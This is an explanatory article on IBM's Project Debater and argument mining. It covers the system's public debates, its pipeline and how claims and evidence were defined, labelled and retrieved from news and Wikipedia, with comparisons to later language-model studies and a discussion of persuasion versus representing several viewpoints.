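# Project Debater: finding claims, summarising evidence and speaking for one side, and how persuading differs from representing several viewpoints

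## What Project Debater was and how its debates ran

Project Debater was an artificial intelligence system that IBM Research built to debate human experts aloud. Given a proposal such as "We should subsidize preschool", it searched some 400 million newspaper articles for arguments for its side and assembled them into a speech of about four minutes. It delivered the speech in a synthetic voice and then replied to its opponent. IBM's laboratory in Haifa, Israel, led the work, which began in 2012. The public first saw the system in 2018.

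### Origins and public debates

IBM sets its researchers "grand challenges", public contests with a goal anyone can understand. Its chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its question-answering system Watson beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A week after Watson's win, IBM asked all its researchers what should come next. Noam Slonim, a computer scientist in the Haifa laboratory, answered with a single slide proposing a machine that could debate. He told Wodecki of the trade publication AI Business that his was one of around 100 proposals, that he had never practised debating seriously, and that the idea felt far-fetched for years after IBM picked it.

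Project Debater first debated in public in June 2018 in San Francisco. It argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, Israel's 2016 national debating champion, and for wider use of telemedicine against Dan Zafrir, another Israeli debating expert. On 11 February 2019, also in San Francisco, it debated the preschool motion against Harish Natarajan, a former European university champion, who won the audience vote. *IBM Showcases A.I. That Can Parse Arguments In Cambridge Union Debate* (Kahn, 2019) describes IBM's November 2019 demonstration at the Cambridge Union, a 200-year-old debating society, where the system assisted two teams of human debaters instead of debating an opponent. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature* in March 2021, gave the first full technical description of the system.

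Chris Reed, a computer scientist at the University of Dundee who was in the audience in 2019 and wasn't involved in the research, told Scientific American that the system was "far from perfect" on stage. He also called the research a tour de force of engineering.

### The format

The team simplified the parliamentary style that university debaters use. A moderator announced the motion, both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, and then they took turns speaking, for a total of ten minutes each. Project Debater argued in favour of the motion and spoke first.

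| Stage | Time per side | Project Debater | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 15 minutes | Searches its articles and prepared texts | Plans a case |
| Opening speech | 4 minutes | Case for the motion | Case against, with a first reply |
| Second speech | 4 minutes | Rebuttal and further points | Rebuttal and further points |
| Closing speech | 2 minutes | Final rebuttal and summary | Final rebuttal and summary |

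The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and the speaker who gained more supporters between the two votes won. A speaker could therefore win even if most of the audience still disagreed with them.

Fortune (2018) reported, citing IBM, that the company chose the two motions for June 2018 from a longer list and pre-arranged none of the arguments, apart from a brief introduction. According to Slonim's (2021) slides in *Advances in Debating Technologies*, the team took the preschool motion for the 2019 debate from its test set, which it had kept out of training to measure the system on new motions, and picked one that seemed likely to make a meaningful debate. Nobody intervened once the debate had begun. The system had therefore not been trained on the preschool motion, but its makers had chosen a motion they expected to suit it. The *Nature* paper's results over 78 motions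 are a better guide to how it usually performed.

### The basic terms

The *motion* is the proposal under debate, which IBM's early papers call the topic. A *claim* is a concise statement that directly supports or contests the motion, such as "Preschool prepares children for school." *Evidence* is a sentence that supports or contests the motion by giving a reason to think a claim is true or false, rather than just asserting it. For example, a newspaper might report that researchers followed a group of children and found better grades among those who went to preschool. *Stance* is whether a sentence supports or contests the motion.

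These definitions are narrower than everyday usage because software had to apply them one sentence at a time. The software would miss an argument that a columnist built over a whole page unless one sentence stated the point.

To find such sentences, the team trained *classifiers*, which are programs that sort items into categories. One of IBM's takes a sentence and a motion and scores how likely the sentence is to be evidence on that motion. The engineers set a threshold, and the program keeps the sentences that score above it.

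Precision and recall measure how well this works. *Precision* is the share of returned items that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all correct items that the program returns. For example, 1,000 sentences might mention preschool, and 50 of them might be real evidence. If a classifier returns 40 sentences and 36 of them are evidence, its precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%, and its recall is 36 out of 50, or 72%. With a higher threshold, it might return only ten sentences, all of them evidence, which would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 20%.

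IBM's team favoured precision over finding every relevant sentence, because the system would speak any wrong sentence to the audience, and one with the wrong stance would help the opponent. Missing a sentence usually mattered little, since a few minutes of speech need only a small part of what the newspapers contain. But the strict thresholds did hurt on some motions. Among 36 motions that Slonim and colleagues examined closely, the best-rated group averaged 1,496 words over the three speeches and the worst-rated group averaged 793. For the worst-rated group, either the newspapers had too little on the subject or the filters had removed too much.

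Anyone who wants to report every view on a question faces the opposite trade-off, because a strict filter may drop the only sentence that expresses a minority's opinion.

### One motion through the four modules

To argue for the motion "We should subsidize preschool", Project Debater draws on about ten billion sentences from articles in the LexisNexis news archive. IBM's software indexed each sentence in advance by its words and by the people and ideas it mentions. Once the motion arrives, the *argument mining* module searches this index for sentences on preschool that look like claims or evidence, ranks them with neural networks and sorts them by stance. It keeps the sentences in favour as material for speeches and uses those against to predict what the opponent may argue. The *argument knowledge base* adds texts that fit many motions. People wrote or edited these in advance and grouped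 them by theme, so texts on subsidies can serve a debate on preschool as well as one on electric cars. After the human speaks, the *rebuttal* module converts the speech to text, checks which of the predicted claims the opponent made and selects a reply to them. The *debate construction* module then removes repetitions, groups the remaining arguments by subject, chooses among the groups and fills in a speech template paragraph by paragraph, and a speech synthesiser reads out the result.

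Across the 78 motions, mined sentences made up 41.8% of Project Debater's output and material from the knowledge base 27.0%. Replies to the opponent, including the opposing claims that introduced them, made up 13.7%, and stock phrases the remaining 17.6%.

### Why a pipeline

Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single "end-to-end" neural network could take in a motion and produce a finished speech, partly because a debate requires so many different skills. They drew two more reasons from a comparison with board games. A chess program can learn from the result of each game, but a debate often has no clear winner, which leaves a program little to learn from. There were also far too few recorded debates to train on. Training data was easier to get for smaller tasks. People can label hundreds of thousands of sentences as evidence or not evidence, and the team can then measure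 that component separately and replace it when a better method comes along.

Mistakes add up in a pipeline. If a sentence has to pass through five components and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only about 77% of the time. Slonim showed some of what could go wrong. One component looked for alternatives to the subject of the motion, so that a speech against surrogacy could recommend adoption. The same component could also suggest global cooling as "a welcome alternative to global warming".

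Project Debater was thus a chain of separate programs, several of which contained neural networks. It was not a large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text and writes new sentences on request. The software made its arguments by selecting, trimming and joining existing sentences, so nearly every argument in a speech came from a newspaper article or from a text that a person had written or edited. The team's doubts about a single model were reasonable for the technology of the 2010s, but they no longer hold, because one large language model can now write the opening speech and the rebuttal from a short request.

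### Two aims

In its June 2018 announcement, IBM gave the project two purposes, saying the system would "help people build persuasive arguments and make well-informed decisions". DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reposted the announcement as *IBM AI Learns the Art of Debate* (2018).

Persuading an audience and representing several viewpoints are different jobs. A persuasive speech argues for a position chosen beforehand and succeeds if the audience moves towards it, so the speaker answers good points for the other side or leaves them out. Representing several viewpoints means describing the views people hold, each in a form its holders would recognise. This can succeed without changing anyone's mind, but it fails if it leaves out a view, however well the rest is written.

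In Project Debater's software, persuading and representing several viewpoints were closely related. Slonim explained to Amer, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, that the system looked for pieces of text that were relevant to the topic, argued something about it, and supported the system's own side. Without the last criterion, the same search returns arguments from both sides, and argument mining was already collecting the opposing ones so that the system could rebut them. To report the debate fairly, a person or a program would still have to decide how much room each side gets, which arguments are really the same, and what to do with people whose view is neither for nor against.

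### After the debates

In October 2018, IBM described Project Debater as a proof of concept with no marketing plan, according to Axios' *IBM’s argumentative AI* (2018). By March 2020, the company was moving parts of the technology into Watson, its brand of business software. These included better handling of idioms such as "a can of worms" and a tool that classifies the clauses in contracts, according to Fortune (2020).

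The team stopped improving the live debater. Slonim told Wodecki that it made little sense to share the system in one piece, so the researchers split it into separate services. *Project Debater APIs* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2021) describes twelve web services that other people's programs could call, free for academic use and under licence for companies. Some detect claims or evidence, classify stance or rate the quality of an argument. Two produce finished text. Narrative generation turns a collection of arguments into a speech for whichever side the user requests, while key point analysis reduces a collection of comments to a short list of main points and counts how many sentences match each. Users could therefore get either a case for one side or a summary of what everybody had said, both built with many of the same components.

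Key point analysis became the team's new direction. In October 2020 it appeared on the television series *That's Debatable*, where it condensed large numbers of opinions into a handful of points (Fortune, 2020). IBM also applied it to surveys of its employees. The team continued to work on persuasion too, and began building a dialogue system with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University that was meant to encourage people to take the COVID-19 vaccine. Slonim led IBM Research's work on practical uses of large language models from 2022 to 2025, and left for Google Research in Israel in September 2025.

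## Claims: what counts as one and how they were found

Before Project Debater could argue, it had to find sentences in ordinary prose that made a point about the motion. *Context Dependent Claim Detection*, by Levy, Bilu and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory (2014), first set out this task and proposed a method. The team was still using the paper's definition of a claim in 2021.

### The definition

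The paper's full term for a claim is *context-dependent claim*. The context is the motion, so the same sentence can be a claim for one motion and irrelevant to another. A claim must be general, concise and directly relevant to the motion.

Levy and colleagues trained a group of people to label examples, and told them to mark a piece of text as a claim only if it met five criteria:

- Strength: it directly and strongly supports or contests the motion.
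- Generality: it deals with a fairly broad idea.
- Phrasing: it is grammatical and makes sense as a statement by itself.
- Text spirit: it keeps the spirit of the text it comes from.
- Topic unity: it deals with one subject, or at most two related ones.

They illustrated the definition with five sentences for the motion "The sale of violent video games to minors should be banned". The second and third are shortened here.

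| Sentence | Claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Violent video games can increase children's aggression | Yes | Names a harm, which counts in favour of a ban |
| Video game addiction is compulsive playing that disrupts daily life | No | Defines a term and takes no side |
| Many TV programmers argue that their shows only mirror real violence | No | Makes a claim, but about television |
| Violent video games should not be sold to children | No | Repeats the motion in other words |
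| Video game publishers unethically train children in the use of weapons | Yes | Condemns the publishers, which counts in favour of a ban |

Researchers could test the sentence about aggression, whereas the one about publishers is largely a moral judgement. Both count as claims, and neither has to be true. The television sentence fails the strength criterion. Someone could argue from it that if television only reflects violence, perhaps games do too, but that takes an extra step, and the definition requires a direct connection. Repeating the motion gives an undecided listener no new reason to accept it. None of the five criteria mentions repetition, but the team later added a separate category for it when they sorted the system's mistakes.

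The definition also leaves out the views of people who don't take a side. A parent might care mostly about clearer age ratings and have no opinion on a ban. A sentence expressing that view of violent games would not count as a claim on this motion.

### How it differs from neighbouring ideas

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 model of argument is a starting point for many researchers, defined a claim as a conclusion whose merit must be established. Whether a sentence is a claim in his sense depends on its role in somebody's argument. The television programmers are making a Toulmin claim because they put forward a conclusion they would have to defend. Levy and colleagues fixed the motion in advance and asked only whether a statement bears on it. Under their definition, a statement can count as a claim even if no reasons are given near it. They found this definition easy to explain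 to labellers, which mattered because the software would learn from the labellers' decisions.

Another task that looks similar is *textual entailment*, in which a program judges whether the truth of one text most likely follows from another. "Violent video games should not be sold to children" more or less entails the motion because it means nearly the same thing, so it fails as a claim. The sentence about aggression is a good claim but doesn't entail the motion. Someone who thinks parents should decide could accept it and still oppose a ban. Entailment also deals with statements that are true or false, which doesn't suit opinions or calls to action.

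A program could also look for claims without knowing the motion. Marco Lippi and Paolo Torroni proposed this version of the task in 2015, according to *Unsupervised corpus-wide claim detection* (Levy, Gretz and colleagues, 2017). Their program had to find every claim in a text, whatever the subject. In 2014 the IBM team had considered something similar, with one component to find claim-like sentences and another to check their relevance. They decided against it because they thought labellers would struggle to decide what counted as a claim without a motion, and because it would have required more rounds of labelling. Combining the two steps made mistakes harder to diagnose. When the system chose a bad sentence, somebody had to read it to find out whether it contained no claim or a claim about something else.

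### The labelled data

The team picked 32 motions at random from iDebate, a debating website, on topics ranging from atheism to US responsibility for the Mexican drug wars. For each motion, five people searched Wikipedia separately for articles likely to contain claims. Five people then read each article and marked candidate claims. Five people voted on each candidate, and the team kept those that at least three accepted. This produced 976 claims from 326 articles, or about 30 per motion. Only about 2% of the sentences in these articles contained a claim, even though the articles had been chosen as likely to contain them.

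The labellers often disagreed. To measure how much, the team used *kappa*, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two labellers each accept half of the candidates, they would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. The average in the voting round was 0.39. Levy and colleagues considered this relatively high for a concept so hard to define, but it still means that trained people working from the same guidelines often gave different answers. The majority vote hides some of this disagreement, because a candidate needed only three votes out of five to become a claim.

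### One claim in ten thousand fragments

A claim is often only part of a sentence, so the software had to find the right sentence and then decide where in it the claim started and stopped, which made the search much larger. A typical sentence in the data had 23 words, and any run of three or more consecutive words could in principle be the claim. A 23-word sentence contains 231 such runs, which the team rounded to 200. Each motion had about ten relevant articles, with an average of 155 sentences each. That gives about 300,000 candidates for each motion, of which around 30 were real claims.

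Only about one candidate in 10,000 is a claim, so even a very good classifier would return far more wrong candidates than real claims. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the other candidates, it would return about 3,000 of them along with the 30 real claims. Levy and colleagues therefore split the work into three stages, each of which discards most of what it receives. Claims make up a larger share of the candidates that remain, and the later stages can use slower methods because they handle less text.

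The first stage examines about 1,500 whole sentences per motion and keeps the best 200. It uses *logistic regression*, a simple classifier that weights each feature of a sentence and turns the weighted total into a probability. Some features compare the sentence with the motion. For example, the program checks whether the grammatical subject resembles the wording of the motion, and it looks up synonyms and broader or narrower terms. Other features concern the sentence alone, such as how many emotionally loaded words it contains, how subjective it is and whether it has the conjunction "that", as in "critics argue that". The program also learned patterns combining the two kinds, such as "that" followed by a word from the motion and then a loaded word like "unethical".

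The second stage finds where the claim begins and ends. A quick filter estimates how likely each possible fragment is to be a claim, using just four words or punctuation marks: the fragment's first and last, and the ones immediately before and after it. The ten most likely fragments in each sentence are kept. A second logistic regression then picks one of the ten, based on the fragment and the text on either side of it. For example, a "that" just before the fragment counts in its favour, while a "that" inside it may count against it. Other features are whether the fragment could be a grammatical sentence and whether the cut has left a quotation mark or bracket unmatched.

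The third stage combines the scores from the first two with a few new features, including how complicated the fragment is, and returns the 50 best candidates.

The team tested the system on each motion in turn after training it on the other 31.

| Stage | What it keeps | Average result | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 200 of about 1,500 | 9% contain a claim; 73% of all claim sentences survive | 2%; 13% |
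| Boundaries, quick filter | 10 fragments per sentence | The claim is among the ten in 98% of claim sentences | 4% |
| Boundaries, final choice | 1 fragment per sentence | Correct in 50% of claim sentences | 0.4% |
| Ranking | 50 fragments | 12% are claims | 0.008% |

The system did far better than chance but was not nearly accurate enough for a live debate. Of the 50 fragments it returned for each motion, about six were claims on average, and for at least one motion there were none. Among its top five, only 23% were correct on average. The first stage missed about a quarter of the sentences containing claims, and the second marked the wrong start or end of the claim in about half of the rest, so only a little over a third of the claims could reach the ranking stage intact.

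However, a fragment counted as correct only if it matched a labelled claim exactly, so an extra word at one end made it wrong. The team took the top ten results for each motion from a slightly earlier version of the system and had five people review the 249 apparent mistakes among them. The reviewers accepted 27 as good claims that the original labellers had missed or marked slightly differently, and another three with small corrections. The largest group by far, 145 fragments, failed on strength. For example, the statement that physical education now offers a greater variety of activities is relevant to a motion to make the subject compulsory, but doesn't help either side.

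Extracting a fragment also removes its context. One of the paper's examples is a Wikipedia sentence in which critics argue that "violence in games hardens children to unethical acts", followed by a note that no conclusive evidence supports this. Only the quoted words count as the claim. That would suit a debater in favour of the ban, but an honest summary would also need to attribute the claim to critics and mention the lack of conclusive evidence.

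### Finding claims without labelled examples

Labelling was expensive, and the 2014 system also needed people to choose suitable articles first. In 2017, Levy and colleagues tried to do without either. They searched the whole of English Wikipedia, about 83 million sentences, starting from the word "that" because it often introduces a claim, as in "opponents claim that affirmative action has undesirable side-effects".

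The researchers limited themselves to motions about a single concept with its own Wikipedia page, such as affirmative action. A program linked phrases in the text to Wikipedia pages, so a search for affirmative action also found sentences about "positive discrimination". The links also kept different subjects apart, whereas a plain word search for "marriage" would have returned many sentences on same-sex marriage, a separate motion that people argue about more.

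For 100 motions, the team collected 1.86 million sentences that mentioned the relevant concept. About 10% of them had "that" somewhere before the concept. The team then looked for words that followed the concept in this 10% more often than would be expected from its share of all the sentences. Removing nouns, numbers and a few other kinds of word left 586. Levy, Bogin and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an argumentative content search engine using weak supervision*, list some of the most telling, including "should", "unconstitutional", "wrong" and "harmful".

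The final search asked for "that", the concept and one of these words, in that order. To see whether each part helped, the team had people check samples:

| What the sentence must contain | Share with a relevant claim | Typical number of matches per motion |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | 2.4% | 4,872 |
| "That", then the concept | 4.8% | 493 |
| "That", then the concept, then a claim word | 9.8% | 74 |

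Each extra condition roughly doubled the share of sentences that contained a claim, but removed most of the sentences. The system then ranked matches higher if their words were close in meaning to the concept and if "that" and the claim word were close together. It took everything after "that" as the claim.

On 50 new motions, claims made up 32% of the system's top five results and 22% of its top 50, compared with 23% and 12% for the 2014 system. The newer system seems to have done better with a few rules and no training examples, whereas the 2014 system needed hundreds of hand-labelled articles. But the comparison favours the newer system, because its test used only motions that Wikipedia covers well and people judged its results directly, while the 2014 system's results had to match an existing label word for word. Agreement between the judges was no better than before, with a kappa of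 0.38.

The search missed any claim phrased differently, such as "Clearly, qualifications should be the only determining factor when competing for a job", which argues against affirmative action without mentioning it. The system also dropped sentences with the name of a person or place after "that", because the team wanted general claims.

In 2018 Levy and colleagues used the same cues to train neural networks through *weak supervision*, in which a rule labels the training examples automatically. Many of the labels are wrong, but with enough examples a network can still learn something useful. However, it may learn only the rule. If every positive example contains "that" before the concept, a network can get a perfect score by looking for "that".

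The team avoided this by hiding the cue. They trained one network only on the text after the concept, using sentences with "that" directly before the concept as positive examples and sentences without it as negative ones. Because the input left out "that", the network had to learn how sentences continue when they contain claims. They trained a second network only on the text before the concept, using sentences with a claim word after the concept as positive examples. The system averaged the two networks' scores and could score any sentence that mentioned the concept.

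People checked the new system's top 50 results for each of the 50 test motions, and 30% contained a claim. A rebuilt version of the 2017 system reached 23% on the same motions with the same kind of judging, so this comparison is fairer than the previous one. Of the new system's results, 28% had neither "that" before the concept nor a claim word after it, and 22% of those were claims, so the networks had learned something about how claims are worded beyond the two cues. They had not learned to take the speaker into account, and one high-scoring sentence described Scratchy, the cartoon cat in *The Simpsons*, suggesting that wind power is cheap and safe.

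The team also tested the networks on a set of web texts that other researchers had labelled for arguments on eight subjects, including abortion and nuclear energy. They measured performance with *F1*, which combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are. For example, precision of 90% with recall of 10% gives an F1 of 0.18. IBM's best version scored 0.69, against 0.66 for a system trained on human labels. The labellers of the web texts, however, had required an argument to include some evidence or reasoning, so they rejected "We need stricter laws and swift death penalty", which IBM counted as containing a claim. In a sample of 50 sentences that the networks had accepted and the labellers had rejected, about a quarter were like this.

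IBM later went back to using human labels, but many more of them. The claim detector that Bar-Haim and colleagues described in 2021 was trained on 90,000 labelled sentences from the news archive, and a separate program that found where each claim began and ended was trained on 52,000. Both used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, which other researchers could adapt to tasks like this one with a few thousand examples or more.

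### What trained detectors learn

Detectors of this kind can score well for the wrong reasons. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) tested BERT and three similar models on 17 sets of labelled sentences, including one IBM built from Wikipedia in 2015. The best model trained on IBM's set scored 0.85 on it (the average of its F1 scores for arguments and non-arguments), while models trained on the other 16 sets scored only 0.72 to 0.77.

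They then deleted punctuation and words that hold an argument together, such as "because", "against", "that" and "the", which removed about half of each sentence. Models trained and tested on what remained of IBM's set still scored 0.75 to 0.81. This suggests that the models relied heavily on subject matter and had learned which words tend to occur in claims in that collection. The scores also overstate how well the models would do in a real search, because Feger and colleagues used equal numbers of arguments and non-arguments, while non-claims outnumbered claims by about fifty to one in the 2014 articles. IBM partly guards against the reliance on subject matter by testing on new motions, where a detector can't score well just by having learned the vocabulary of old ones.

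### Large language models and the definition

A large language model can look for claims by following written instructions, without labelled examples. In 2025 and 2026, the results depended heavily on how researchers defined a claim.

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, asked models to find verifiable scientific claims in research grant summaries. With no training examples, OpenAI's o3 scored an F1 of 0.92 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91. Verifiability is a fairly clear test that would exclude IBM's sentence about unethical publishers.

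Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss4Arg*, got a very different result using the booklets that the Swiss government sends to voters, which set out arguments for and against each proposal. The task was to separate claims from *premises*, the statements that support them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only about 0.43 at finding claims, while a much smaller model trained on labelled booklets scored 0.774. GPT-5.4 labelled roughly 500 premises as claims in each of the four languages.

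The twelve students who labelled the booklets also found this hard, and all twelve agreed on fewer than a third of the passages. Overall agreement was 0.548 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle many labellers. Most of the disputes were about claims and premises, and one Italian labeller marked far more claims than nearly everyone else. IBM's definition avoids the need to tell the two apart. "Violent video games can increase children's aggression" might be a premise for a larger point about public safety, but it supports the ban either way, so it is a claim. GPT-5.4's low score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how the model would do at IBM's task. The difficulty of separating claims from premises can't fully explain the score, however, because the model also dismissed many real claims and premises as not part of any argument.

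Tying claims to a fixed subject, as IBM did, seems to help. Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea for research papers in *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, defining a claim as a contestable, checkable statement about a named method, dataset or task. Three specialists labelling the same 60 sentences agreed with an alpha of 0.80. A majority vote of three language models scored an F1 of 0.864 on a larger set, although the models tended to find more claims than the people did. On the shared sentences, the vote agreed with the human majority about as well as the least consistent specialist agreed with the other two. The specialists were reading papers in their own field, so some of the improvement over IBM's 0.39 probably comes from the labellers and the material.

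None of these studies tested a model on IBM's original task. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks on finding, judging and writing arguments, but leaves out IBM's task because IBM's definition of a claim was too specific to one application. On the argument-mining tasks in *ArgBench*, the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.54 with instructions alone and 0.60 with four examples.

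Researchers still haven't agreed on what counts as a claim. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) contrasts argument mining, where a claim is usually the conclusion of an argument, with fact-checking, where it is any factual statement of public interest. A fact-checker would therefore want to check IBM's sentence about aggression but would have little reason to check the one accusing publishers of acting unethically. The paper adopts a third definition, under which a claim has to make a point or express an opinion but needn't belong to an argument, so "Trump is great" is a claim and "It's raining" isn't.

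Better models may not resolve the disagreements. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 language models with human labellers on a range of text-labelling tasks. The models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people disagreed about among themselves, and the models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. If the same is true of claims, a different group of labellers would have marked many of a model's remaining "errors" as correct.

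## Evidence: what supports a claim and how it was retrieved

An audience has little reason to believe a claim without support, so Project Debater searched separately for evidence, meaning single sentences that give a reason to think a claim is true or false.

Rinott, Dankin and colleagues (2015), in *Show Me Your Evidence*, used a slightly different definition. Their software took a claim as well as a topic and looked for a passage that directly supported the claim. The table gives shortened versions of their examples for the claim that performance-enhancing drugs can harm athletes' health, in a debate about using these drugs in professional sport.

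| Passage | Evidence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A study of 320 athletes linked anabolic steroids to mood disorders | Yes | Reports a relevant result |
| An international cancer agency classes some steroids as probably carcinogenic | Yes | Gives an authority's judgement |
| An Olympic champion had repeated miscarriages after taking drugs | Yes | Describes a relevant case |
| More than 50 million people regularly use heroin, cocaine and synthetic drugs | No | Gives a figure, but not about harm to athletes |
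| US regulators don't approve ibuprofen for young babies because of possible liver damage | No | Shows a risk, but not to athletes |
| Doping can ultimately damage your health | No | Repeats the claim |

Rinott and colleagues counted a passage as evidence if it made a claim more persuasive, even if it didn't prove the claim. They accepted stories such as one champion's illness because these can affect listeners strongly, though one case can't show that doping is harmful. They also accepted evidence for moral claims. For the claim that doping is in the spirit of sport, they accepted a philosopher's opinion that biological manipulation embodies that spirit.

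### Studies, experts and anecdotes

The 2015 paper divides evidence into three types:

- Study: the results of a quantitative analysis of data, as numbers or as conclusions.
- Expert: testimony from a person or organisation with known expertise or authority on the topic.
- Anecdote: a description of an episode involving particular people, or a particular place or time.

To create training data, the team used the same two rounds of labelling as for claims. People marked passages that supported a claim from the same Wikipedia article, and the voters also chose each passage's type. This produced 3,057 pieces of evidence for 1,734 claims across the 39 topics used for training and testing. Some topics had much more evidence than others. Labellers found expert evidence for 95% of the claims about US responsibility for the Mexican drug wars, but for only 10% of those about banning gambling.

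The software considered every run of one to three consecutive sentences within a paragraph. It first scored each passage without using the claim, based on whether the passage made sense by itself and whether it looked like evidence of a given type. One sign of expert evidence was a person or organisation followed closely by a verb such as "believe" or "conclude". The software kept the best 15% of passages, then compared them with the claim for closeness in meaning and agreement in sentiment. A final component skipped claims that seemed unlikely to have any evidence.

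The team scored the results for each claim by the position of the first correct passage. The score was 1 if that passage came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The team then averaged the scores across claims.

| Type | Pieces of evidence | Claims with at least one | Score on those claims | Score using similarity of meaning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1,018 | 31% | 0.37 | 0.09 |
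| Expert | 1,896 | 46% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Anecdote | 382 | 17% | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The right-hand column shows why the software needed to learn to recognise evidence. A passage can be very close in meaning to a claim without supporting it. For the claim that aid is ineffective, two of the system's top four passages were correct, including one reporting that many econometric studies had found no effect of aid on the speed of development. One of the incorrect passages described harmful side effects of aid, which supports a different claim. The other named an inquiry into aid and a person who had testified to it, but didn't include the inquiry's findings.

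These scores cover only claims that had evidence. When the software also had to decide which claims to answer, it scored 0.25 for studies, 0.34 for experts and 0.04 for anecdotes. There were few anecdotes to learn from, and their wording is often only loosely related to the claim. IBM's later retrieval system looked only for study and expert evidence, so it would not have looked for one family's experience of preschool.

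### Getting more out of few labels

By 2018 the team had dropped the intermediate claim and was looking for sentences that bear directly on the motion. In *Will it Blend?*, Shnarch, Alzate and colleagues (2018) had people label 5,785 Wikipedia sentences on 118 topics. To count as evidence, a sentence had to clearly support or contest the topic, make sense mostly by itself, and be convincing, "something you could use to sway someone's stance". The labels used to train the software to recognise evidence therefore depended partly on how persuasive people found each sentence.

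Neural networks usually need more examples than this, so the team added weak labels like those it had used for claims. It used one rule to label about 253,000 Wikipedia sentences according to whether "that" came before the topic. It used a second rule to label another 16,402 examples from a debating website, treating introductions as neutral and everything else as argument.

The network trained first on the weak labels alone, then on all the weak and hand-made labels together. In each later round, the share of weak labels fell steeply, for example to 5% and then 0.25%, while the hand-made labels stayed. The network could thus learn general patterns from the large, unreliable set and correct them with the small, reliable one. With weak labels from the debating website, 1,000 hand-labelled sentences worked about as well as 2,500 without weak labels, though the benefit shrank as the number of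 hand-made labels grew. Simply pooling the two kinds of label didn't help, and it reduced accuracy when the weak labels came from the "that" rule.

### Searching 400 million articles

Ein-Dor, Shnarch and colleagues (2019), in *Corpus Wide Argument Mining*, moved the search from Wikipedia to the newspaper archive. They aimed for precision well above 90%, because a system that is right 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of getting at least one of three arguments wrong (1 − 0.9³).

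Long before anyone announced a motion, IBM's software split the articles into sentences and indexed each one by its words, the Wikipedia concepts, people, organisations and numbers it mentioned, and any words from prepared lists, such as words that express approval or are typical of research reports. Existing tools for linking words to Wikipedia concepts were too slow for ten billion sentences, so the team wrote a simpler one that relied mainly on Wikipedia's redirects and was about 20 times faster than a commonly used alternative. In one of the tests that Bar-Haim and colleagues report, 76% of the new tool's links were correct and it found 62% of the concepts.

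For a new motion, the system ran queries for sentences that contained certain kinds of words in a set order, with gaps allowed. One query for study evidence looked for a research word, then "that", then the topic, then a sentiment word. For a motion on gambling, it found a sentence in which research from the University of Glasgow warns that gambling is a public health issue. Another query, from the tutorial by Slonim's team, looked for a number, the topic and a connecting phrase such as "according to". It found a Gallup poll in which 69% of Americans called gambling morally acceptable. The system ran the most productive queries first and stopped once it had 12,000 sentences for each type of evidence.

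A neural network then scored every retrieved sentence, and the system ranked the sentences by score. Labelling random sentences from the archive would have yielded hardly any evidence to train the network on, so Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked sentences for 239 motions with the simple classifier from 2015 and had people label the top 40 of each type. They trained a better network on these labels, had people label its top 40, and repeated the process. Each round produced more real evidence and exposed the mistakes the current network was most confident about. The final set had 198,457 labelled sentences, a third of them evidence. Agreement between labellers was moderate (kappa 0.47).

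The best network was a version of BERT that took both the sentence and the motion as input. On 100 new motions, 95% of its top 40 sentences were evidence, compared with about 30% of a random sample of the sentences the queries returned. It could make some subtle distinctions. For the motion that blood donation should be mandatory, it accepted a study finding that donors had an 88% lower risk of heart attack and stroke, and rejected a statistic that students gave about 80% of the blood collected in one country. On a motion about banning force-feeding, it rejected a sentence about senators trying to "force-feed" the public a repeal of Obamacare.

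On the 2018 test set, accuracy rose from 74% to 78% when the team retrained the old network on the new data, which had more labels, and to 84% when they also switched to BERT, a newer type of network, and included the motion in its input. The size of the archive also mattered, as precision was clearly lower when the same system searched Wikipedia, which is about 50 times smaller and may not contain 40 good sentences on a given motion.

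The system left out a lot of evidence to achieve high precision. Its search missed any sentence that didn't mention the topic or didn't match a query. Ein-Dor and colleagues also tested the network on web texts in which other researchers had labelled arguments of every kind. At the usual threshold, 88% of the sentences it accepted were arguments, but it found only 16% of all the arguments in the texts. Most of the arguments it rejected cited neither a study nor an expert. IBM had designed it to reject such arguments, but people often use them when debating public questions.

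Even a highly ranked sentence had to pass several more confidence thresholds before it could enter a speech. Slonim and colleagues found that the short speeches on the worst-rated motions lacked text from the archive more than any other content.

### Ranking evidence by how convincing it is

The archive often held far more evidence than a four-minute speech could use. Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues (*Are You Convinced?*, 2019) built a program to choose the sentences that people would find most convincing. They showed labellers two pieces of evidence on the same topic and asked which they would use in a conversation if they could use only one. Longer arguments tend to win such comparisons because they contain more information, so the team paired sentences of similar length. About ten labellers judged each pair. The team kept a pair only if at least 60% of its labellers preferred the same sentence,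 which left 5,697 pairs on almost 70 topics.

The program used a *Siamese network*, two identical copies of one neural network. Each copy scores one sentence, and training adjusts both copies together so that the preferred sentence scores higher. Afterwards a single copy can score any sentence, so the system can rank a list without comparing every pair.

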